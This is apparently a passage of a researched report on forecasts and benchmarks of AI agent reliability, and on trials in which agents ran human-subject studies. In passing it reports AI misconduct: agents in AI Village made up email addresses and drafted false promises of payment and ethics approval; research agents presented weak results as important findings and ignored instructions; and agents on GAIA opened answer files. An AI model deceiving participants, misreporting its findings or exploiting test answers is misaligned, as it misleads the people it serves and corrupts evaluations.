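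Other people read the same report more cautiously. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), METR itself ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and found that human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant. So even a company with unreleased models and strong reasons to use them was closer to the weak or middle form than to the strong one.

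The group's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down and that it advances as fast as is technically feasible (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The Forecasting Research Institute asks what will actually happen, so the two sets of dates differ partly because they answer different questions.

### Two cautious predictions

Gartner, a business research and advisory company, predicted in 2025 that over 40% of agentic AI projects would be cancelled by the end of 2027. Use of agents could still grow quickly if firms start many more projects each year, since a firm that starts ten and cancels four still has six. A cancelled project has not necessarily failed, because a firm may drop a working agent when a cheaper product replaces it. The prediction will be hard to check because firms do not have to report the projects they abandon.

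In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that useful agents will take a decade of work (FutureSearch, 2025). Asked about the bottlenecks, he answered, "Actually making it work." FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed to the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. Its forecast of the time until superhuman coders arrive was about three times as long as the other contributors' forecasts.

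Less than four months after the interview, Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year, according to the AI Futures Project. Customers evidently buy agents long before they meet Karpathy's standard. His prediction is mainly evidence against the strong form of the claim, in which the agent has to work without anyone there to step in when it fails.

### Earlier predictions about agents at work

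In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that agents might join the workforce that year. The word "might" made the prediction hard to prove wrong, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in it because it sells agents. The prediction was largely right about programming. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a September 2025 statement that Claude Code was already bringing in over $500 million a year. However, general assistants that could book a trip or order a meal struggled to find regular users.

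*AI 2027* predicted that the agents of 2025 would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, and that many companies would find uses for them anyway. Lifland, one of its authors, judges this broadly accurate, though he thinks coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than the scenario suggested. The prediction was hard to prove wrong because it didn't specify a failure rate.

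The scenario's numerical predictions give a stricter test. Early in 2026, Lifland estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, the authors regraded the predictions and put the pace at 70–90%, but by then they had dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had been much too high. Dropping them may explain part of the increase. In November they estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. The same document therefore contains support for both "behind schedule" and "ahead of schedule", depending on the measure.

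One of the scenario's errors was overestimating how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, so any extrapolation from that estimate would have started too high. Lifland and his co-authors later lowered the estimate, after a controlled trial by METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer with AI tools than without them.

In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. Meta invests heavily in AI, so his admission of slow progress is more credible than a promise of fast progress would be. However, the remark does not indicate how much slower progress was, and agents may still be advancing quickly even if they fall short of an optimist's expectations.

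### Benchmarks and practical use

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would score on tests. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast AI's score on a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment under the post, that score meant solving five of the 15 problems, so each problem moved the score by nearly seven points.

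The experts' record on mathematics is similar. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

Forecasters who follow AI closely did better, but they also had to revise their forecasts. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later she thought it would pass 100 hours. Both numbers are above the 16-hour limit of METR's current tasks, so neither forecast can be scored with confidence using those tasks.

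Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts from 421 people with the results for 2025. Most of them found the survey through an AI newsletter or social media. Half of the 421 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. This table shows some of their median forecasts.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
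|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

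OSWorld is the benchmark most relevant to surveys, because building an online form requires similar skills. Even these optimistic forecasters underestimated progress on it. However, they overestimated progress on SWE-bench, as *AI 2027* did, so forecasters don't always underestimate benchmark progress.

Forecasts about practical use have a different record. The State of AI Report predicted that by 2026 a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through agents that complete the purchase, which its scorecard marks as a miss. A prediction that agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery "end-to-end" was partly right. Shopping is the better comparison for the middle form, because both involve handing over an existing routine that includes spending money. A single discovery would show that agents are capable of making one, but not that they are widely used.

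Naam finds a larger error in forecasts about task length. The chart published with *AI 2027* predicted that agents would by now complete software tasks several months long. He calculates that this is more than 100 times the length of the tasks they can complete with 80% success in real research at OpenAI and Google. The comparison is a fair criticism of anyone who quotes the chart as a prediction about office work, but it is somewhat unfair to *AI 2027*, which used METR's scale and warned that real work could differ.

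Revenue is the main evidence on the other side. The forecasters in Epoch AI's comparison expected it to grow about threefold, and the result was almost twice their forecast. An outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. Companies and individuals were paying for far more AI than even enthusiasts had expected, which suggests they found it useful. But revenue includes chatbot subscriptions, and a small number of programmers who run agents all day can account for a lot of spending, so it is weak evidence of how many market researchers have given an agent access to their recruitment account.

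### Why dates for general AI do not settle the question

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Under the institute's demanding definition, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks in that occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Experts put the chance of this before 2100 at 80%. If it happens, their median date is 2050, and they give a 25% chance that it comes before 2040. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

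A survey agent has to do one kind of work to an ordinary standard, not outperform nine out of ten lawyers, and in the middle form a person still checks the results. The experts who chose 2050 for AGI also expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2030, so they saw no contradiction in a twenty-year gap. Citing their AGI date as evidence against routine agents confuses the two questions.

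An early date for AGI would be more informative than an early date for a superhuman AI researcher, because a system that can do all office work can run a survey. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, agents will be capable of the strong form well before the end of 2029, though research organisations, ethics committees and panel companies would still have to allow unattended studies. A superhuman AI researcher is a narrower achievement, because it could be excellent at improving language models, where experiments return a score, and still be unable to predict whether a question about Sunday opening will offend the people who work on Sundays.

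### What forecasters still disagree about

Much of the apparent disagreement would disappear if everyone forecast the share of new routine studies that agents will mostly run by the end of 2029, with people approving the important steps. A share of one quarter is compatible with Karpathy's forecast of a decade, Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects, and a forecast of AGI in 2050.

The remaining dispute is whether performance on real work will stay a constant factor behind performance on benchmarks. Naam estimates that benchmark-based projections give agents an 80% horizon 33 times as long as the one they achieve inside OpenAI. If that factor, which is about five doublings, stays constant, real work lags by 20 to 35 months at the doubling times used earlier, and agents at OpenAI would pass an 80% horizon of eight hours between mid-2028 and autumn 2029. This is less favourable than the earlier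 estimate from OpenAI's 50% horizon, because agents there fail at many short tasks, but it still falls before the deadline.

Naam thinks the gap is growing. If so, the eight-hour mark could slip into the 2030s. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist quoted from the Guardian in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), expects the "enormous inertia" of the real world to cause further delay. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect automated research to speed up AI progress so much that a lag of a few doublings would soon stop mattering. Their prediction for 2027 can be checked two years before the deadline, and OpenAI's monthly success rates should show before then whether performance on real work is catching up.

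## Benchmark tests of agent reliability

OpenAI's success rates and METR's time horizons are averages over many tasks, but a user has to decide whether to give an agent a particular task. Suppose a research company runs ten equally common kinds of study, and two agents each complete 80% of its studies. Agent A always succeeds at eight kinds and always fails at the other two, while Agent B has an 80% chance of success with every kind. Once the company knows which eight kinds A can do, it can give A those and do the rest itself. With B, it has to check every study delivered, because any of them could be a failure.

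Running every task several times distinguishes the two agents. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, pass^k is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's overall score is the average over its tasks. The calculation is similar to the earlier one for a survey of many steps, except that k counts repetitions of the whole task rather than steps within it.

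| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

B looks almost perfect when judged by pass@5, a measure that suits a programmer who can run five attempts, test each one and keep the best. It is unsuitable for recruiting, where every attempt costs money and reaches real people. Real agents fall somewhere between A and B, as METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 showed.

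Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports pass^5, the share of tasks a model completes in all five runs, for 18 models on routine office tasks. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 52%, and about 60% under the most lenient scoring. Toloka sells data for training and testing AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

### Twelve measures in four dimensions

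*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the most thorough attempt to measure agent reliability. It borrows its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where engineers study how a system fails as well as how often. It uses twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions. The preprint covered 14 models, and the conference version covers 15, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

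| Dimension | What the metrics measure | What a failure could look like in a survey |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost the same | Two runs on the same data reach different conclusions |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | "Adults in Ohio" works but "Ohio residents over 18" does not |
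| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and both together | The agent is equally confident about sound and faulty analyses |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | The agent pays participants the wrong amount |

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions, each with a single correct answer, that require searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26. Neither benchmark includes a survey, but GAIA resembles the background reading for one, and τ-bench resembles dealing with participants and their payments.

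Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail with 20% probability. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model checked whether the agents had broken rules, which adds some uncertainty to the safety scores.

Outcome consistency for each task is (2p − 1)^2, where p is now the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Over many runs, Agent A would score 1 and Agent B 0.36. Five failures out of five also give 1, because the metric is designed to measure consistency regardless of how often the agent is right.

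Princeton University's *Benchmark* page lists GAIA scores separately. On GAIA, a model that answered only 25.7% of the questions correctly had an overall reliability of 0.82, almost the same as the 0.84 of the most accurate model, which answered 79.2% correctly. A reliability score is therefore little help in deciding whether to delegate unless the accuracy is also known.

The main measure of predictability is the Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average of (c − y)^2, where c is the agent's stated confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that succeeds 79.2% of the time could score 0.84 by stating 79% confidence on every task. The most accurate model on GAIA scored 0.80, so its confidence ratings were less useful than a constant 79%.

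Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would give 0.5. The most accurate model on GAIA had a discrimination of 0.57, so a supervisor who checked only the work it was unsure about would miss many of its errors. Some research teams might reasonably prefer another model, which was 68.5% accurate but had a discrimination of 0.80.

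Rabanser and colleagues calculate the safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 6% of tasks, at about half the maximum severity, still scores 0.97. They keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but serious harm. On τ-bench, newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

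### Reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. They suggest that consistent behaviour is easier in customer service, which has a fixed set of actions, than in open-ended web research. Running a survey involves both tasks with a fixed set of actions and open-ended ones.

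Princeton University's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists current scores. The least accurate model succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an overall reliability of 0.69. The most accurate succeeds 80% of the time and has a reliability of 0.85. These scores exaggerate how far reliability gains lag behind accuracy gains, because the reliability score averages in robustness, and most models already handle tool faults and changed formats almost perfectly. Between these two models, the failure rate falls by about three quarters and the distance from perfect reliability falls by about half. Reliability has still improved more slowly than accuracy, but "small improvements" somewhat understates the change.

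The preprint also understated consistency, because an error in its formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree. With the correct formula, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score 0.85 if one of the five runs differed from the others on about a quarter of the tasks and all five agreed on the rest.

Two of the remaining weaknesses matter particularly for surveys. Agents tend to choose the same kinds of action in each run but take them in a different order, so a survey agent might test the form only after inviting respondents. Agents also cope better with a broken tool than with a reworded request. On the dashboard, models lose between 4% and 24% of their accuracy when a request is reworded, so researchers should be careful about changing a brief that works.

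Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so greater capability does not solve every reliability problem. This may be because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The team set most models to give their most probable output, which removes one source of variation, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent than these results suggest.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons they could be wrong. First, their choice of metrics was partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments. Second, if accuracy becomes very high, it might not matter what kinds of failures remain, but they think unattended, high-stakes work would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%. Third, reliability could be improving fast even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line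 through the reliability scores would reach 100% in three years, but they reject that projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

The 99.9% threshold is too strict for the middle form of the forecast, in which a person approves the important steps of a routine questionnaire. It is closer to what the strong form would need if an agent handled personal data or large payments.

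### Long tasks on a computer

The original OSWorld benchmark, on which agents beat the forecasts for 2025, consists of computer tasks that take a person about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in a revised version. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours.

In one of them, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial, find the right amount on messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and use an old reimbursement website. A new email arrives partway through and changes the task, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. Running a survey involves similar administrative work: building the form, entering the payment details and responding to messages while the study is live.

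A program checks the final result of each task on 27 points, on average. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent tested, satisfied every point on only 20.6% of tasks, but its average score with partial credit was 54.8%. The tasks it did not fully complete therefore earned about 43% of the available credit on average. Partial credit can be misleading for a survey, because a form with every question in place but the wrong age limit would pass most checks, and the company would pay to recruit the wrong people.

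The agents were mostly competent at individual actions. They failed because they forgot stated constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. The earlier assumption that an agent notices 80% of its failures therefore looks too optimistic for long office tasks.

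If an agent that tends to guess also decides when to consult a person, it may not do so when it should. An approval step built into the scaffold is safer because it stops the agent before the launch, however confident the agent is.

Scores on this benchmark also depend on the scaffold. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets an agent run written commands as well as click and type, whereas most official baselines rely on clicking and typing. It also uses a single model, which serves as both the agent and the simulated user and is used in the evaluator. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with the official ones.

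A similar benchmark, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, tests newer models on 122 professional tasks from 55 branches of industry. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, with average scores just above 70%. These figures are higher than those from *OSWorld 2.0*, but they do not measure progress because the tasks differ. Both benchmarks show a large gap between partial and complete success.

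### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on work that clients have paid for. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 projects from 23 fields, including data analysis, software, architecture and video. Scale AI says the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200. These projects are much closer in length to a survey project than most benchmark tasks are.

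Human graders compare each result with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, with no partial credit for nearly finished projects.

The best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter. That is an increase from about six projects to about 39. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports July scores of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best score before those three was 4.17%.

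A more than sixfold increase in nine months means doubling about every three and a half months. That pace cannot continue for long on a scale that ends at 100%, but claims that agents are stuck near zero on paid work are now out of date. Many of the projects require 3D models, drawings, video or sound, which routine surveys don't need, so agents may do better on surveys than the 16.1% score suggests. On the other hand, the freelancers' projects come with a clear brief and involve no respondents.

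### Open research questions

Rabanser and Kapoor also helped to test whether agents can do original research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave each question to an agent with six days, $3,000 for model use, further computing power and web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

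The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and suggested directions close to those of the original authors. They then ruled those ideas out using small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as important findings.

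More time or money would probably not have helped much, since both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. Automated reviewers criticised the drafts dozens of times and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the length limit.

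The same habits could spoil a survey. An agent might recruit too few people to detect a difference, report that no difference exists, and respond to a critical reviewer by adding a caveat about the sample size. An approver who sees only the final report would read that caveat, although the study needed more respondents.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues chose these reviewers over anonymous ones because conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The team also repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, and nearly all the same failures appeared.

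A leading conference also sets a far higher standard than a routine study needs to meet. A questionnaire about library opening hours, for example, doesn't need to be original. The results are therefore stronger evidence against agents as independent researchers than against agents that follow a method someone else has chosen.

### An attempt to automate Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026 a writer at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to get agents to do three of the organisation's own tasks, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the results and gives the writer's forecasts of when an agent would do each task well enough for the result to be used.

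| Task | Result | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | The site worked, but its figures were wrong and features were missing | Late 2027 |
| Analyse supplied data and write an article | Readable, but with so many errors that the writer preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | The agent copied the main text to one site and invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

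The article task is the closest to a survey. Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article from the questions and results of the survey of forecasts for 2025 discussed earlier. Its first draft left out some of the questions and explained the forecasters' errors with claims the data didn't support. The writer made about forty comments over two rounds, and Claude fixed some of the problems but introduced others.

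The agents had unexpected difficulty copying the finished article, a task that takes the writer about two hours. They garbled the text, and at one point an agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent it to more than 10,000 subscribers. The writer stepped in, and the garbled version was not sent. An agent running a survey could similarly send out a faulty questionnaire by clicking the platform's launch button.

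This was an informal test by one person, who could have got better results with more effort. Its advantage is that the writer knew what usable work looked like, so the tasks did not have to be ones a program could score. The forecasts gave each of the three tasks a 5% to 10% chance of success by the end of 2026 and at least an even chance by early 2029, which is within the deadline for the forecast about surveys.

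### Newer models and messier work

Most of these tests used models that developers have since surpassed. Epoch AI's writer used Claude Opus 4.5 for the article. *OSWorld 2.0* used Claude Opus 4.8, as did Kirgis and colleagues. In November 2026 the newest models on Princeton's reliability dashboard were still GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, the technology is advancing faster than many of the frameworks for evaluating it.

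The delay can matter a great deal. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8. Even an old model can improve with a better scaffold. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, includes CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published studies from their code and data. Opus 4.5's score rose so much with the Claude Code scaffold and corrections to some grading errors that the Princeton team declared the benchmark solved. The team has since paused adding new models to the leaderboard. A low score from early 2026 is therefore weak evidence that today's agents would fail.

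The objection is stronger against particular scores than against the general pattern. When Princeton added newer models to its reliability tests, all of them were clearly more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The best agents on Snorkel AI's benchmark earn most of the partial credit but still fail more than half of the tasks. The Princeton dashboard does not yet have comparable reliability scores for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so these models could be exceptions to the pattern.

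Some old scores may also have been too high. The Princeton team found that agents could open a file containing GAIA's answers and that many agents had gone directly to websites that hosted the answers. The team has since removed the answers from the file and blocked the common websites.

Another objection to benchmarks, including METR's, is that their tasks are cleaner than real ones. GPT-5.2 matched human experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from many occupations, yet Epoch AI's writer still found the economic effects of AI muted in February 2026. Benchmarks have to be quick to score and easy to repeat, which favours tasks with a clear brief and a definite end. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark. They expect AI to become more useful as scores rise, but think the tasks are too self-contained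 for a high score to show that AI could automate a whole profession.

This objection applies especially to surveys. *OSWorld 2.0* includes changing information and a user who can answer questions, but a program can still compare the result with a known end state. A good questionnaire has no such end state, because the respondents' reactions are part of the result.

However, benchmarks can be harder than real work in one respect, because the agent usually has to finish alone. At a company, a researcher would notice the agent's misunderstanding and correct it on the first day. Benchmark scores are therefore a better guide to the strong form of the forecast than to the middle one.

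### From a score to a decision

A benchmark can show whether an agent is capable of a type of task, how it tends to fail and how it compares with other agents under the same conditions. It cannot show how many organisations will use the agent, because that also depends on how much effort it takes to check and repair its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants have spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers review their output. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably could be a useful assistant but unfit to work alone.

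The example of a 40-hour study shows how much repair matters. We again assume that a person spends eight hours checking the agent's work and finds every failure. The table uses the best success rates from three benchmarks, although their tasks are not surveys and are mostly shorter.

| Success rate | Human hours per study if failures mean starting again | Human hours per study if repair takes half as long |
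|---|---|---|
| 16.1% (Remote Labor Index) | 42 | 25 |
| 20.6% (*OSWorld 2.0*) | 40 | 24 |
| 45.9% (*Agents' Last Exam v1.1*) | 30 | 19 |

At the two lower success rates, agents save no time if every failed study has to start again, but even the lowest rate saves 15 hours if repair takes half as long as starting again. Partial scores of 55% to 77% suggest that much of the work in a failed task may be worth keeping, though the Epoch AI writer found it easier to rewrite a flawed article than to fix it. Whether the middle form of the forecast makes economic sense may depend on repair time, which none of these benchmarks measures.

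A research company could measure an agent's reliability with studies it has already completed. It could give the agent the original brief for each study, reword the brief between runs, and have experienced staff record which versions they would accept and how long the others take to fix. Running each study five times would give the company its own pass^5, and comparing the agent's confidence with the staff's verdicts would show whether its warnings are reliable. This would test the questionnaire, analysis and report at little risk, but not recruiting or complaint handling, which require live participants.

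## Trials in which agents ran studies with real participants

Since 2025, several teams have let agents recruit and question real participants. In one trial, six agents spent two weeks collecting answers that were useless for the experiment they had planned. In another, a system launched nine experiments on its own, and each finished collecting data in under an hour. The trials used some of the same models, so the choice of model explains only part of the difference in results, and the amount of preparation people did beforehand explains more.

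### Two weeks on the open web

In AI Village, a public project, staff set a goal for models from several companies, which each have a computer and internet access and share a group chat. In September 2025 the goal was to design, run and write up an experiment on people. The agents were GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. According to Tekofsky's *Research Robots*, the staff's account of the attempt, they worked for 30 hours over two weeks. They chose to study how much people trust recommendations from an AI.

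The agents' first plan was far too large. AI Digest's day-by-day record, *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, describes three factors with three, three and two levels, which makes 18 experimental conditions. Each condition had five scenarios, for a total of 90 versions of the material. The agents calculated that they needed 126 participants, seven per condition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also invented laboratory rooms, time slots and human experimenters, although the agents had no premises and no budget. A Claude model wrote the record, which includes a warning about possible mistakes, so the staff's account is the safer guide where the two differ.

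After four days of planning, a staff member told the agents to start an experiment they could run with a computer and the internet. The agents' drafts promised money, confidentiality and ethics approval that did not exist, so staff also sent three messages to keep them from misleading participants. Confidentiality was impossible because anyone can read AI Village's logs. The agents removed that promise and warned respondents that their answers would be public. GPT-5 separately built a survey with false promises of payment and an ethics review board, but never sent it to anyone.

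Claude Opus 4.1 made the final questionnaire in Typeform, an online form service. The free version allowed only ten responses, so staff paid for an upgrade at $59 a month. Recruiting participants was harder. Twitter suspended some of the agents' accounts, Reddit blocked their access, and Discord stopped them with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out bots. On Hacker News, o3 skipped the step of declaring that it was not a robot and spent an hour waiting for a confirmation email. It then went back to make the declaration but failed the audio test that followed.

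The agents wrote to more than 25 professors with almost no success. Tekofsky reports that they had made up most of the addresses in their main email campaign. After that campaign and a post on Twitter, they had 39 responses, heavily skewed towards male graduates aged 25 to 34.

When Claude Opus 4.1 exported the data, it found no record of which condition each person was in. The agents had asked for the last digit of each respondent's birth year, intending to use it for random assignment, but none of them had built a rule for assigning conditions from the digit. The digit alone could not have covered all 18 conditions, because it has only ten possible values. Even with a working rule, 39 people would have been about two per condition. Three agents had tested the form on themselves beforehand, and the missing assignments should have been visible in their answers. Claude Opus 4.1 instead concluded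 from the three responses that the pilot sample was biased.

*What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky's review of the project's first nine months, lists the 39 recruits among achievements that were "almost fully autonomous". That seems generous, since staff had pushed the agents to shrink the design, corrected their promises, paid for the form and reminded them which recruitment channels worked best. The agents also had no indication that the condition was missing until the study was over.

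### Three manuscripts from one dataset

Explore Science, a company in Brisbane, built a system for research, with more than 50 agents that specialise in jobs such as reading papers, writing code and reviewing drafts. *Closing the empirical loop* describes how the system produced three psychology manuscripts about visual memory, the ability to rotate objects in the mind, and how vividly people picture things.

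People supplied the two tasks and the questionnaire, all already validated by other researchers, and put them online with participant information and a consent form. An ethics committee approved the work. Within those limits, the agents chose hypotheses, calculated a sample size of 288, wrote an analysis plan and created a draft study on Prolific. The system could have published the draft with a single command, but the researchers chose to check the settings and publish it themselves. Two experimenters then watched for messages from participants throughout data collection. Of the 288 recruits, one produced no data and ten did not finish, which left 277.

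All three manuscripts used those 277 people, so the trial tested recruiting only once. The agents had calculated that the second study needed 120 participants and the third 566, so the third had less than half its planned sample. All three studies reported weak or absent relationships between the abilities they measured. Such results are harder to interpret when the sample is small, because it may be too small to detect a modest relationship.

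The system took about 17 hours per study and cost $114, on average. The cost varied greatly by stage.

| Stage | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research idea | 1 h 59 min | $6.69 |
| Method and sample size | 17 min | $1.91 |
| Draft study on Prolific | 30 seconds | $0.08 |
| Data analysis | 8 h 32 min | $52.61 |
| Deciding on follow-up experiments | 6 min | $0.66 |
| Figures and tables | 3 h 46 min | $29.16 |
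| Writing | 1 h 45 min | $15.54 |
| Review and final document | 29 min | $7.48 |

These figures exclude about $4,500 in payments to participants, or roughly $16 per recruit, and the time people spent preparing the tasks, obtaining ethics approval and monitoring the study. The recruitment draft took half a minute and eight cents of computing to prepare, but publishing it committed nearly 40 times as much money as everything else the system did for a study. Having a person check the draft for 15 minutes would be a trivial delay compared with the possible cost of a mistake.

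Human scientists assessed the manuscripts in the manner of peer review. They praised the writing, the data screening and most of the statistics, and then listed a variety of errors:

- **Theory.** The third manuscript applied a model of visual memory to unrelated tasks and presented a link as new without mentioning related research. The second made a false claim about a debate in the field. Both drew conclusions that the data did not support.
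- **Statistics.** The first did not discuss a significant relationship that appeared in its own table. The second treated two perfectly correlated measures as independent. The third ran many unnecessary tests.
- **Consistency.** The second gave different numbers of participants in different sections. The third was unclear about whether the cut-off for excluding data was the planned 70% or the 65% it actually used.
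- **Presentation.** Some graphs had no axis labels, and one table had the word "Negligible" where the size of an effect should have been. People often had to choose the best version of a figure.

Most of these errors would still leave a manuscript looking complete. A specialist could find most of them by reading closely, but a manager who read only the summary would miss nearly all. In the middle form of the forecast, whoever approves the report would need to be able to do the analysis themselves.

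The researchers also tested the contribution of the system's internal reviewer agents by removing them from one stage at a time (method, analysis, figures or writing) and running the study three times for each stage. Of the 12 runs, three failed completely and another three produced manuscripts with missing parts. Without a reviewer for the analysis, the agents also used much smaller samples and split up data they should have analysed together. Three runs per stage are too few to estimate failure rates reliably, but the results suggest that much of the system's reliability came from the reviewers' checks.

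However, the researchers found that a misconception in the research question or method usually survived several rounds of review by other agents, because later agents built on it instead of questioning it. This supports the earlier suspicion that errors at different steps are not independent. It also suggests that a person's time is most useful at the start of a study, before the agent has spent much or invited any participants.

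Five repetitions of the third study, with the reviewers in place, all started from the same research question and the same 277 people. They used considerably different analyses but reached the same broad conclusion, which is encouraging for the analysis and the writing. They did not test whether the system would consistently recruit well or find the same result in new participants.

Explore Science funded the work, employs most of the researchers and keeps the system's methods proprietary. The system's review process is based on Paper Wizard, another Explore Science product. The researchers have published the data, analysis code and manuscripts, so outsiders can check the results, but they cannot run the system on their own studies. No journal has peer-reviewed the manuscripts, because the major scientific publishers do not accept fully autonomous work.

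### Nine experiments about coin flips

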